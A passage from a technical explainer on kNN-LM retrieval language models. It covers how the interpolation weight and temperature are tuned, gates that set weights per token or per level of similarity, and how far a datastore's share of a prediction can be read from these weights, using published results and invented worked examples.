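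Xu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 3 in steps of 0.1. A temperature of 1 was close to the best for approximate search with approximate distances, which they call a coincidence of the original settings, but not when either the neighbours or the distances were exact. With the full datastore and a tuned temperature, exact distances did better than approximate ones for the same approximate neighbours, as Khandelwal and colleagues had found. Exact search still did slightly worse than approximate search, so temperature doesn't fully explain the difference.

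Temperature and λ can partly make up for each other. A concentrated retrieval distribution is costly when it is wrong, which keeps the best λ down, whereas a flatter one can safely have more weight. Two invented systems show how far this can go. Both use the same base model, which gives every true token a probability of 0.20, and each has the weight that maximises its likelihood:

| Retrieval | λ | Fraction of tokens | p_kNN of true token | Final p | Datastore share |
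|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.25 | 40% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 62.5% |
| | | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Flatter | 0.50 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 75% |
| | | 60% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 33% |

The two systems have identical final probabilities, and so the same perplexity, but the second has twice the weight and twice the average share. Its retrieval distribution is half the concentrated one and half a copy of the base model's, so the extra weight all goes to the copy. Raising the temperature of a real kNN-LM doesn't do exactly this, because it spreads probability only among tokens that some neighbour has as its value. But the example shows that different weights can give the same predictions, and that it makes sense to tune λ and temperature together. Tuning the temperature takes more storage than tuning λ alone, because the program has to keep each neighbour's distance and whether its value was the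 true token in order to recompute p_kNN.

Geng and colleagues tried every combination of three weights (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), four temperatures and two values of k, the number of neighbours. They did this for each datastore and reused the best settings on other tasks. Setting λ = 0 is always possible and gives back the base model, so a weight that maximises likelihood can't do worse than the base model on the text used for tuning. The choice of tuning text matters because this guarantee doesn't extend to other text. When the datastore of mathematics textbooks raised perplexity on Wikipedia text, the best weight at that temperature must have been lower, and possibly zero, because the total log probability has only one peak as λ varies.

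### Concentrated retrieval distributions

Retrieval distributions tend to become more concentrated as the base model grows. *Memory Decoder* reports that, with 1,024 neighbours, the most probable token gets about 50% of the retrieval probability with GPT-2 small and 93.48% on average with GPT-2 large. It attributes the difference to larger models' higher-dimensional vectors, which exaggerate differences in distance, and to their better representations of context, which make more of the neighbours agree. It doesn't give the temperature behind these figures, so part of the difference could come from how the distances were scaled.

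At a concentration of 93.48%, a token's share depends mainly on whether it is retrieval's first choice. The next table assumes a weight of 0.25 and treats the average concentration as if it held for every token:

| p_LM of the token | Share if it is retrieval's first choice | Largest possible share otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | 68% |
| 0.10 | 76% | 18% |
| 0.50 | 38% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 26% | 2% |

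In the last column, the token gets all of the remaining 6.52%. Most tokens other than the first choice get much less, and many get nothing.

In the limit, retrieval puts all of its probability on one token, and the datastore share is zero whenever that token is wrong. If it is right for a fraction c of the tuning tokens, their mean share must be λ / c for the overall mean to equal λ. With λ at 0.25 and retrieval right 40% of the time, the mean share is 62.5% for the hits and zero for the misses, as in the first invented system above. The 25% average would describe the text as a whole well, but almost none of its individual tokens.

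### Comparing weights from two systems

Published weights can differ partly because of notation. *SILO Language Models* multiplies p_LM by λ and p_kNN by 1 − λ, so a λ of 0.7 there would be 0.3 in the convention used here. Published weights also depend on which values were tried. For new domains, *Memory Decoder* tried only 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, which locates the best value only roughly.

Other weights were never tuned for the systems that used them. Liu and Kim took 0.25 from the 2019 paper and used it with both GPT-2 XL and a 124-million-parameter model trained on 50 million words of child-directed speech. They also varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 1,024, which would normally change the best weight. This doesn't undermine their comparison of rare and common words, but their 0.25 can't be read as the datastore's average share of the prediction. *Memory Decoder* also keeps the kNN-LMs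 it compares against at 0.25, while tuning the weight of its own network. This may understate how well the kNN-LMs could perform, because GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia and unfamiliar text usually needs a higher weight.

Weights tuned for likelihood have the same meaning across systems: each equals the second component's average share on that system's tuning text. Weights tuned for task accuracy don't have this meaning, because the equality comes from maximising likelihood. *Memory Decoder* tuned its weight separately for nine classification tasks and got values from 0.05 to 0.60.

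Even a properly tuned weight doesn't measure how much the second component helps. Xu and colleagues also replaced the datastore with extra output layers, which they trained and then mixed with the base model in the usual way. One of these layers got a weight of 0.994, so its average share was about 99%. The mixture had a perplexity of 21.32, the same as the new layer alone, compared with 21.75 for the base model. The real datastore had a weight of only 0.271 but lowered perplexity to 19.17, about six times the improvement. The new layer used the same vector as the base model's own output layer and predicted slightly better, so it got nearly all of the weight while adding very little.

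The safest comparisons are within one system, with one thing changed at a time. When Khandelwal and colleagues enlarged the datastore, the best λ rose, and so did the datastore's average share of the true tokens' probability on that text. If two systems differ in base model, keys, search precision or temperature, a gap like the one between 0.17 and 0.27 could come entirely from how the program computes distances.

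## Predicting the weight for each token

A fixed weight of 0.25 applies at every position, whether the next token is a surname or the word "of". A gate is a rule or small network that sets λ separately at each position, so it can raise the weight where retrieval helps and lower it elsewhere. The share formula stays the same, but λ is now the weight at that position. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, trained a network of 6.9 billion parameters to imitate a retriever and still used a fixed weight to mix in its predictions, tuned on validation text where a benchmark supplied any.

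### The best weight in hindsight

The mixture formula can be rearranged to

p = p_LM + λ · (p_kNN − p_LM)

For a single known target token, the interpolated probability is linear in λ, so the best weight is 1 if p_kNN is higher than p_LM and 0 if it is lower. An intermediate value such as 0.25 can be best only as a compromise between several tokens.

Xu and colleagues use "oracle" for the perplexity obtained with the best weight at every token. Their base model has a perplexity of 21.75, which retrieval lowers to 19.10 with the best fixed weight and to 14.08 with the oracle weights. These last two figures are for a version that compares vectors by inner product; with squared distances, they are 19.17 and 14.23. Going from the best fixed weight to the oracle weights would lower perplexity nearly twice as much as adding retrieval with a fixed weight did.

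No real gate can match the oracle, because the oracle uses the actual next token to choose its weight. A gate has to choose one weight before the next token is known, and that weight applies to every candidate. In the soup example, the oracle would pick λ = 1 if the next word were "salt" or "sugar" and λ = 0 if it were "pepper". The three words would then score 0.64, 0.36 and 0.30, which add up to 1.30, so the scores aren't a probability distribution.

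Suppose that the word after such contexts really is "salt" 53.5% of the time, "sugar" 24% and "pepper" 22.5%, which are exactly the mixture's probabilities at λ = 0.25. The long-run perplexities would be:

| Weight | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (base model alone) | 2.80 |
| 0.25 (best weight set in advance) | 2.75 |
| Oracle | 2.13 |

No predictor could do better than 2.75 here, because the mixture already gives the true probabilities. The oracle goes lower only because it uses the outcome. So a better gate may close part of the gap between 19.10 and 14.08, but no model can close all of it. The oracle figure doesn't show how large the closable part is.

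Oracle weights can also lower perplexity without a datastore, because an oracle can choose between any two distributions that make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues tried replacing the datastore with output layers. With one that used the same vector as the datastore's keys, the mixture's perplexity was 20.35 with a fixed weight and 16.95 with oracle weights.

### Setting the weight before the search

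He and colleagues built a gate, the retrieval adaptor, mainly to save time by skipping searches that were unlikely to help. Gates that use the neighbours' distances, as in *Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2021), or their similarity to the context, as in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, can't save a search because they need its results. The adaptor uses only what is available beforehand:

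- the context vector f(x)
- the base model's highest probability for any token, and the entropy of its distribution, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability
- how often the last one, two, three and four tokens occur as a sequence in the training text
- how many different words follow each of those sequences there

A small network first expands each of the single numbers into a longer vector, so that the 1,024 numbers of the context vector don't outweigh them. Everything then goes through a network with four hidden layers of 128 units each, which outputs log λ and log(1 − λ).

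Training maximises the average over positions of

log p(true token) − a · λ

with a set to 0.05. The first term is the log-likelihood, as in tuning a fixed weight. The second is an L1 penalty, a cost proportional to the size of the weight. Its purpose is to push weights towards zero, so that there are more searches to skip.

A penalty of 0.05 can change a weight substantially where the likelihood hardly depends on λ. Suppose the network can't tell apart a group of contexts in which the base model always gives the true token a probability of 0.50, while retrieval gives it 0.60 half the time and 0.42 the other half. The weight that maximizes likelihood is 0.625. With the penalty, the best weight is zero, because the average of p_kNN / p_LM is 1.02 and would have to exceed 1.05 for the best weight to be above zero. Using a weight of zero instead of 0.625 raises perplexity by only about 0.6%.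 A low weight from this adaptor can therefore mean either that retrieval would have made the prediction worse or that it would have helped too little to outweigh the penalty.

He and colleagues trained the adaptor on 90% of the validation text and kept the other 10% for checking. They didn't use training text because the base model may have overfitted it, which would make retrieval look less necessary than it is on new text. Retrieval would also look too reliable, because each context would find its own entry in the datastore, as it would when tuning a fixed weight. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel. Training took a few minutes on one GPU because only the adaptor's parameters change.

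At prediction time, the program sets a chosen fraction of the smallest weights to zero and skips those searches. The results on WikiText-103 with half of them skipped were:

| | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 18.66 | 3,847 |
| Search at every token, fixed weight | 16.65 | 277 |
| Half of the searches skipped | 16.67 | 530 |

Every skipped token has a datastore share of zero, so half of the tokens lost whatever share they had under the fixed weight, and perplexity barely changed.

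The adaptor chooses which searches to skip and sets the weight for the rest, and He and colleagues tested these two functions separately. The adaptor kept most of its advantage over random skipping when all the remaining searches used one constant weight. Learned weights combined with random skipping brought only a minor gain. The adaptor's ranking of positions is evidently useful, but there is much less evidence that the difference between a weight of 0.3 and a weight of 0.4 is meaningful.

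The simple inputs also mattered more than the context vector. With half of the searches skipped, perplexity was 16.63 with all inputs, 16.71 without the context vector, and 17.03 with the context vector alone.

How many searches a program can skip depends on the text. He et al. also added a datastore of English legal text to a base model trained on news, which lowered its perplexity on legal text from 106.56 to 12.64. The best fixed weight was 0.9. On legal text, the adaptor could skip only 10% of the searches before perplexity rose by 0.1.

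### Training the gate to pick the better component

A more obvious way to train a gate is to have it copy the oracle, by classifying each position according to whether p_kNN is at least as high as p_LM for the true token. He and colleagues tried this first, but in preliminary tests the classifier did no better than skipping searches at random. They attribute this partly to noisy yes-or-no labels. Such labels discard the size of the difference. The token "development", which has a probability of 0.998 from retrieval and 0.124 from the base model, gets the same label as a token with probabilities of 0.125 and 0.124, although only the first difference noticeably affects perplexity.

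Gao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient k-Nearest-Neighbor Machine Translation with Dynamic Retrieval*, object to the labels for a different reason. A translation program often outputs the most probable token, so raising the probability of a token that already ranks first doesn't change the output. In their validation text on information technology, retrieval gave the correct token at least as high a probability as the translation model did at 69.8% of positions. The translation model already ranked the correct token first at 77.9% of those. So more than half of all positions were labelled for a search that couldn't improve the output. Gao and colleagues label a position for a search only if the translation model doesn't already rank the correct token first and that token occurs among the neighbours, which was true of 16.8% of the examples.

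They also tested how well a likelihood-trained gate, modelled on the adaptor, identifies the searches to skip. They measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the gate skips most of the searches it should and few others. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.60 across five kinds of text and three cut-offs for the weight.

They then trained a second network, with the same inputs, as a classifier and compared its output with the first gate's weight. The two differed by 0.15 on average, and by more than 0.2 at 29% of positions. For a token with the same probability under both components, a difference of 0.15 in the weight would change the datastore share by 0.15.

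This is consistent with the finding that the adaptor works, because Gao and colleagues cared about which word ranks first, while He and colleagues cared about the probability of the true word. A gate can be good for one purpose and poor for the other, so its weights should be interpreted in light of the purpose it serves.

### A weight for each item in the vocabulary

The gates so far give one weight to each position. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *knn-Adapter*, also tried giving different weights to different candidates at the same position. They wanted to adapt models that outsiders can use only through an interface that returns vectors and probabilities, so they left the base model alone, built a datastore from text in the new domain, and learned the mixture weights from validation text. They compared three designs:

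- a single weight λ
- a token-wise version, with a separate weight λ_y for each vocabulary item y
- a context-aware version, which adds an adjustment to each λ_y

To compute the adjustment, the program multiplies each number in the context vector by a learned factor, then takes the inner product of the result and the vector for item y.

Their perplexities with the smallest GPT-2 model, before any changes to the temperature, were:

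| | Trainable numbers | WikiText-103 | BookCorpus | Enron emails | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 35.92 | 20.22 | 18.94 | 24.61 |
| Ordinary kNN-LM | 0 | 30.77 | 12.49 | 13.09 | 14.02 |
| Single weight | 1 | 30.63 | 12.47 | 12.98 | 14.07 |
| Token-wise | 50,257 | 28.26 | 10.37 | 11.79 | 12.88 |
| Context-aware | 51,025 | 28.26 | 10.40 | 11.76 | 12.91 |

The paper writes the first two designs as functions of the neighbours and the base model's probabilities. Judging by their numbers of trainable values, however, the first seems to be a single learned constant and the second one constant per vocabulary item. That would explain why the single weight does about as well as the ordinary kNN-LM, whose weight Huang and colleagues had already tuned. It would also mean that the token-wise version gives "salt" the same weight after every context. Adding the context made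 almost no difference, so nearly all of the gain comes from giving different words different weights.

### Shares when every item has its own weight

With separate weights, the two terms no longer add up to one over the vocabulary, so the program has to rescale the result:

s(y) = λ_y · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ_y) · p_LM(y)

p(y) = s(y) / Z

Here Z is the sum of s(y) over all items. Rescaling divides both terms by the same number, which cancels in the datastore share:

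r(y) = λ_y · p_kNN(y) / s(y)

In the soup example, let the weights be 0.10 for "salt", 0.60 for "sugar" and 0.20 for "pepper":

| Next word | Weight | Retrieval term | Base-model term | s | Final p | Datastore share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 0.10 | 0.064 | 0.450 | 0.514 | 0.490 | 12% |
| sugar | 0.60 | 0.216 | 0.080 | 0.296 | 0.282 | 73% |
| pepper | 0.20 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0 |
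| Total | | 0.280 | 0.770 | 1.050 | 1 | |

An easy mistake is to keep the old formula and divide the retrieval term by the final p. For "sugar", this gives 77% instead of 73%, and the two parts add up to 105%.

With one weight per position, the average share over all candidates, weighted by their final probabilities, is always λ. With a separate weight for each token, the average in this example is 0.280 / 1.050, or 26.7%, which isn't the weight of any word in the table. It also changes from one context to the next, even if each token's weight stays fixed, because p_kNN and p_LM change.

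The coin-tossing version still works, but with different probabilities. The coin toss selects the datastore 26.7% of the time. The program then draws "salt" with a probability of 23% and "sugar" with 77%, which are the retrieval terms rescaled to add up to one. Based on the neighbours alone, the probabilities were 64% for "salt" and 36% for "sugar", so the datastore share for "sugar" now includes the effect of a learned preference for that word. The weights also affect words with no retrieved neighbours. A higher weight for "pepper" would lower its probability by shrinking its only term, the one from the language model.

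Such preferences can matter more than the retrieved text. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on books with a datastore of Enron emails. Ordinary retrieval lowered perplexity from 20.22 to 18.59, while learned token-wise weights and a learned temperature lowered it to 15.76. They conclude that the weights adapt to the target text wherever the datastore comes from. In such a system, a large datastore share would be weak evidence that the emails strongly influenced the prediction.

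Another problem with the context-aware version is that its published formula does not restrict the adjusted weight to between 0 and 1. If the weight falls outside that range, one of the two terms is negative and the share is no longer a probability.

The learned weights are hard to interpret. They tend to be lower for common words, with a rank correlation between −0.35 and −0.51 with frequency in the datastore. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the base model already predicting common words well. They also suspect that training never updates the weights of uncommon tokens, which then keep their starting value. They explain the clearly higher learned weights for Amazon reviews by the starting value, which was 0.2 for Amazon and 0.1 for the other three collections. Yet starting values from 0.1 to 0.4 gave almost the same perplexity on Amazon, between 12.88 and 12.93. The higher weights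 for Amazon are therefore weak evidence that predictions of reviews rely more on the datastore, since the difference is largely left over from the set-up.

### What else a learned weight reflects

More recent gates usually control networks trained to imitate retrieval, and they are trained for more than good prediction. In *MemSFT*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) train such a network on specialist text and attach it to much larger models. Their gate uses vectors, confidence and entropy from both the network and the larger model. Besides good predictions, its training objective rewards a high weight for the network on specialist examples and penalises a high weight on general ones. A high weight can therefore reflect the text's resemblance to the specialist examples as well as better predictions from the network.

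With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the gate scored 42.92 on a biology benchmark and averaged 83.62 across five general ones. A fixed weight of 0.7 scored 29.65 and 44.34, and a fixed weight of 0.1 left the general average almost intact but scored only 6.28 on biology. Gates don't always help this much. In *Mixture-of-Memories*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) mixed a similar network into GPT2-large, and perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 10.45 to 9.58 with a fixed weight and to 9.61 with a gate. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues' model had to handle two very different kinds of task, so any single weight was badly wrong for one of them.

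Wang and colleagues also print the weights for one answer, in which the model estimates how fast seismic waves travel at different depths. Numbers in the predicted profile have an average weight of 0.99, specialist terms 0.43, and function words such as "the" 0.20. The answer also repeats that the layers are "0.0400 km" thick, and the weights for the characters of that number range from 0.92 to nearly 1. The question had already stated this figure, so the base model could probably have copied it unaided. Even so, nearly all of the prediction would be attributed to the added network unless it gave those characters a much lower probability than the base model did.

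A low weight can be just as misleading. Lu and colleagues' system also has a store of questions and answers that users can extend at any time. They tested the same filled store with two ways of setting its weight. In the first, a separate test decides once per question whether to trust the retrieved answer, and gives it a weight of 0.8 if so. This raised scores by 7.87 to 8.86 points on three question-answering benchmarks. In the second, the gate set the store's weight at each token, and scores rose by only 0.75 to 1.23 points. The gate was trained while the store was empty or nearly so, and its weights stayed low after the store filled up. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to how the gate allocates weight, not to the quality of the store. Removing the training penalty on using the store improved the second arrangement most, so part of the gap comes from the training penalties.

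If a gate sets one weight per position, its weights can be checked to see whether they at least fit the predictions. At the best fixed weight λ, the average datastore share of the true tokens equals λ. If the gate maximises likelihood alone, the same should hold within any group of positions with about the same learned weight. For example, the true tokens at positions with a weight near 0.4 should have an average share of about 40%, because otherwise raising or lowering all of those weights would improve the likelihood. The penalty used by He and colleagues changes the expected average, for weights above zero, to λ + a · λ · (1 − λ). With a at 0.05, that is at most 1.25 percentage points above the weight. A gate can pass this check even if the penalty has pushed many of its weights to zero, as in the example where likelihood alone would have chosen 0.625.

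## Setting the weight by how good the retrieval looks

The retrieval adaptor of He and colleagues sets the weight λ before any search, so a search that finds nothing useful can't lower it. Other gates set λ after the search, based on how close the retrieved neighbours are. A stored passage that nearly repeats the current context should predict the next word better than one that only shares its topic. With such a gate, λ can be read as an estimate of how reliable the retrieved text is, though that reading may be mistaken.

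### A separate weight for each level of similarity

In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues first checked whether retrieval helps more when the nearest neighbour is more similar to the context. They sorted the contexts in the WikiText-103 validation set by similarity to their top neighbour, split them into 20 equal groups, and compared the kNN-LM with its base model in each. Retrieval lowered perplexity most in the groups with the most similar neighbours. The pattern was much the same when they measured similarity by shared words, giving rare words more weight (TF-IDF).

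They turned this finding into a gate with four steps:

1. Run the kNN-LM over the validation text and save the similarity of each context's top neighbour, along with both probabilities of the true token.
2. Sort the contexts by that similarity and cut them into 32 equal buckets of about 7,000 tokens each.
3. In each bucket, try the weights 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95, and keep the best.
4. For a new context, find the bucket that matches its top neighbour's similarity and use that bucket's weight.

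To choose the number of buckets, they set the boundaries and weights on the first half of the validation text and measured perplexity on the second half:

| Buckets | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed weight) | 17.091 | 14.989 |
| 2 | 16.909 | 14.854 |
| 8 | 16.665 | 14.727 |
| 32 | 16.629 | 14.722 |
| 128 | 16.619 | 14.724 |

Two buckets give half of the improvement on the second half, and eight give nearly all of it. Beyond 32 buckets, the extra weights improve predictions only on the text used to tune them.

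On the WikiText-103 test set, the gate lowered perplexity by 3.8%, from 16.12 with a fixed weight to 15.50. The base model's perplexity was 18.65. On PG-19, a collection of books, the gate lowered perplexity by only 0.8%, from 43.93 to 43.58. Drozdov and colleagues suggest that books repeat each other less than encyclopedia articles do. They didn't compare the gate with the retrieval adaptor, because the adaptor was designed for approximate distances, so these results don't show which of the two is better.

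Each bucket's weight maximises likelihood within that bucket, so it equals the datastore's average share of the true token's probability there, apart from rounding to steps of 0.05. A weight of 0.60 would mean that when the top neighbour's distance falls in that bucket, the datastore supplies 60% of the true token's probability on average. This doesn't hold at the ends of the range. A bucket in which retrieval is useless still gets a weight of 0.05, because zero wasn't among the options.

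### A confidence score from the ratio of distances

Li, Chen and colleagues dispense with the buckets in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*. Their system, NEST, first finds 40 relevant passages with an ordinary search engine and builds a small temporary datastore from them. It then retrieves up to 1,024 neighbours for each prediction and computes the weight from just two of their distances:

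λ = σ((α − d_min / d_max) / τ)

Here d_min and d_max are the squared distances of the nearest and farthest retrieved neighbours, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The offset α is the ratio at which the datastore gets half the weight. The scale τ controls how sharply the weight changes around that point and is unrelated to the temperature of the retrieval distribution. Li and colleagues call this the relative retrieval confidence. In their notation λ multiplies p_LM, so the formula above is one minus theirs.

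They set τ to 0.1 throughout, and α to 0.3 for tasks based on Wikipedia and 0.2 for legal text. These settings give the datastore the following weights:

| d_min / d_max | Weight with α = 0.3 | Weight with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |

The score is high when one neighbour stands out from the rest and close to zero when all are equally far away. The paper's equation is the version to implement, because its printed algorithm omits the absolute values around the neighbours' negative distances. Without them, the ratio is never below 1 and the datastore gets almost no weight.

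The perplexity results isolate the effect of the gate fairly well, because NEST's other features only apply when it generates text. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat model, perplexity on WikiText-103 was 14.6 without retrieval, 9.8 with a fixed weight of 0.3, and 8.4 with a weight set by the confidence score. With the 70-billion-parameter version, it was 9.9, 7.1 and 6.3, respectively.

Li and colleagues also added NEST's parts one at a time to a kNN-LM based on the smaller model and scored the text it wrote:

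| | WikiText-103 | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 20.1 | 40.8 | 34.8 |
| Confidence score | 24.7 | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| Also copying whole spans | 24.5 | 44.6 | 41.6 |
| Also rejecting unlikely parts of spans | 26.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |

The first column measures word overlap with the real continuation, the second how often the output contains a correct answer, and the third how many of the stated facts are correct. The confidence score accounts for more than half of the total gain on each task. Part of the score's contribution may come from a higher average weight, since Li and colleagues chose the fixed weight by perplexity, and a different fixed weight might have worked better for generating text.

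The weights depend heavily on α and τ. On WikiText-103 validation text, perplexity was lowest with α around 0.4, although the main experiments used 0.3. For neighbours with a ratio of 0.35, the difference between these two values of α alone moves the datastore's weight from 0.38 to 0.62. With a large τ, the weight is close to 0.5 whatever the neighbours' ratio.

Tuning α for likelihood does give the score some meaning. The slope of the total log probability with respect to α is

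slope = [sum over tokens of (r − λ)] / τ

so at the best α, the average share r again equals the average weight. But this holds only over all tokens together. A score of 0.9 can be consistently too high and a score of 0.3 consistently too low, and the averages can still match. The buckets don't have this problem, because each has its own weight. Li and colleagues object that the bucket method needs "excessive tuning", but Drozdov and colleagues tuned all of their weights in under five minutes once they had saved the search results.

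*kNNProxy* (2026), which uses retrieval to help detect text written by language models, also uses a sigmoid to turn the quality of the neighbours into a weight. It judges quality by how far away the neighbours are and whether too few of them hold most of the retrieval weight. A single dominant neighbour therefore counts partly against retrieval, whereas in NEST it raises the weight given to retrieval. As in NEST, the published λ multiplies the language model's distribution, so better retrieval means a smaller λ.

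### A trust weight and an on-off gate

*A note on k-NN gating in RAG* (Biau and Boyer, 2026) takes a statistical approach to the problem. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the general name for systems that look up text before answering. The paper uses a simplified model that predicts one label from a short fixed list, given a point in space. Biau and Boyer describe the model as a proxy that isn't meant to mirror the details of real RAG systems.

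The retriever in this model gives each of the k neighbours an equal vote, so a label's retrieval probability is simply the fraction of neighbours that have it. A kNN-LM does the same at an infinite temperature. Distance comes in through a separate quantity, the retrieval-trust weight:

w = [exp(−d_1) + … + exp(−d_k)] / k

where d_i is again the squared distance of neighbour i. The trust weight is 1 if every neighbour coincides with the query and approaches 0 as they move away.

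The mixture weight is λ, not w, despite w's name. Biau and Boyer choose λ to minimise the expected negative log probability of the true label plus a penalty of ζ · λ · (1 − w), where the constant ζ sets how much distance matters. He et al. also added a penalty proportional to λ, but at the same rate for every context, whereas Biau and Boyer's rate rises as the neighbours get farther away.

If the gate can only be fully on or fully off, the best choice follows from comparing two costs. Let q(y) be the true probability of label y. The cost of a predictor is its cross-entropy, the average of its negative log probabilities weighted by q:

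c_LM = −Σ q(y) · log p_LM(y)

c_R = −Σ q(y) · log p_R(y)

where p_R is the retriever's distribution. The gate uses retrieval alone (λ = 1) if c_R + ζ · (1 − w) is less than c_LM, and the base model alone (λ = 0) otherwise. Retrieval has to predict better than the base model by more than the distance penalty.

Biau and Boyer then ask whether switching on retrieval brings the prediction closer to the retrieved evidence. They measure disagreement by w multiplied by the probability that the system does not give to the retriever's favourite label, and treat a high value as a risk of hallucination. There are three regimes:

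- **Gain:** the gate is on, and the retriever gives its favourite label at least as much probability as the base model does, so disagreement falls or stays the same.
- **Trade-off:** the gate is on because the retriever predicts better overall, but it gives its favourite label less probability than the base model does, so disagreement rises.
- **No switch:** the gate is off and nothing changes.

The trade-off is easier to see in their artificial test, which has three labels, 2,000 stored points and a base model with different faults in different areas. At one test point, the most likely label has a true probability of 0.63, but the base model is overconfident and gives it 0.92. With enough stored points, the retriever gets close to 0.63. Switching to it raises disagreement by 0.29 but improves the prediction by correcting the base model's overconfidence, so rising disagreement is not always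 a bad sign.

They also tested the gate on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits. They weakened the base model, a simple classifier, by replacing 30% of its training labels with random ones, while the retriever used correct labels. The gated system reached an accuracy of 0.954, against 0.944 for the retriever alone and 0.933 for the base model. Its lead over the retriever amounts to about five of the 540 test images. Adding noise to the images moved them away from the stored ones, and the average trust weight fell from 0.83 to 0.26. At a moderate noise level, accuracy was 0.44 with the gate, 0.39 with the retriever and 0.32 with the base model.

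The rule can't be applied directly because both costs depend on the true probabilities q, which are unknown in practice. A working version would have to estimate the costs, and Biau and Boyer don't explain what replaced q in the digits test. If the test images' true labels replaced it, the gate used information that was unavailable to the two methods it was compared with.

### Two queries through two gates

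In an example with invented numbers, two queries have four neighbours each, and the vocabulary is "salt", "sugar" and "pepper". For both queries, the neighbours' values are salt, salt, sugar and pepper. The base model gives salt, sugar and pepper probabilities of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, and the true probabilities are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The queries differ only in their squared distances to the neighbours, which are each larger by 2 for the second query.

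For the bucket gate, suppose that tuning produced a weight of 0.60 for top neighbours at a squared distance of about 0.1 and a weight of 0.10 for those at about 2.1:

| Bucket gate | Close neighbours | Distant neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.5 |
| p_kNN of "salt" | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| Weight of the bucket | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Final p of "salt" | 0.425 | 0.237 |
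| Datastore share for "salt" | 81% | 24% |

For the on-off gate, set ζ to 1. The retriever counts votes, so it gives "salt" 0.50 and the other two words 0.25 each:

| On-off gate | Close neighbours | Distant neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Trust weight w | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Retriever's cost c_R | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Distance penalty 1 − w | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Total cost of retrieval | 1.22 | 1.87 |
| Base model's cost c_LM | 1.33 | 1.33 |
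| Gate | on | off |
| Final p of "salt" | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Datastore share for "salt" | 100% | 0 |

Both gates use retrieval for the first query and use it little or not at all for the second. With the on-off gate, however, the datastore's share of a word's probability is the same for every word with nonzero probability, 100% when the gate is on and 0% when it is off.

### Close contexts with the wrong next token

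All of these gates measure how well the contexts match, but a prediction depends on which tokens follow them. *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models* (2021) reports that, in a related retrieval model, the first neighbour's value was the correct next token 33% of the time on WikiText-103 and 44% on a collection of news text. The figure was 70% on a dataset in which the model predicts single characters, which are much easier to guess than words.

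Drozdov and colleagues give examples from PG-19 in which the top neighbour is followed by the wrong word, even after they had removed long overlapping passages from the datastore. One context, from a life of Napoleon, ends with theatres "thronged from pit to", and the next word is "gallery". The top neighbour describes a theatre "crowded from pit to", followed by "dome". The two contexts mean nearly the same thing, so a gate based on similarity should give this neighbour a high weight, although its next word is wrong. The first neighbour followed by "gallery" ranks sixth. In an example from Thoreau, the first neighbour followed by the right word ranks 42nd.

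The trust weight has the same limitation, to a greater degree. Biau and Boyer note that wrong labels in the store don't affect w at all, since w depends only on distances. They also prove that as the store grows, w approaches 1 at every point within the region that the stored points cover, so the penalty disappears there even if many of the labels are wrong. w therefore measures whether the store covers this kind of query, which is less than the name "trust" suggests.

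A high retrieval weight is a particular risk for rare words. Nishida and colleagues found that retrieval improves predictions of frequent tokens but worsens those of infrequent ones, mostly because the search fails to return them. At a weight of 0.95, the highest in the bucket gate's range, a token that no neighbour has as its value loses 95% of the probability the language model gave it, compared with 25% at a fixed weight of 0.25. The nearest contexts can be very close even when none of them has the rare word as its value, and their distances don't show that it is missing.

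A bucket's weight already accounts for the misses, because tuning weighs them against the hits. But as with a fixed weight, the datastore's share can be close to 100% for one true token in the bucket and zero for another.

### Using distance twice

A kNN-LM uses distance to weight the neighbours within p_kNN. With one of these gates, it also uses distance to set λ, which might look like counting the same evidence twice.

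The two uses are largely different. In the worked example, adding 2 to every squared distance left p_kNN at 0.574, because the softmax depends only on the differences between distances and not on how far away the neighbours are overall. The trust weight w keeps the information that the softmax discards. It is the denominator of the original p_kNN formula, the sum of exp(−d_j) over the neighbours, divided by k.

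In the extreme case of a single neighbour, p_kNN is always 1 for that neighbour's value, at any distance, and only the gate can take closeness into account. If gates mainly add this missing information, they should help more when there are few neighbours. The validation results of Drozdov and colleagues on WikiText-103 fit that:

| Neighbours | Best fixed weight | Perplexity, fixed weight | Perplexity, bucket weights |
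|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 17.10 | 16.63 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 16.66 | 16.19 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 16.31 | 15.90 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 16.06 | 15.72 |

The improvement shrinks from 0.47 with one neighbour to 0.34 with 1,024. Using 64 neighbours with the gate works better than using 1,024 with a fixed weight.

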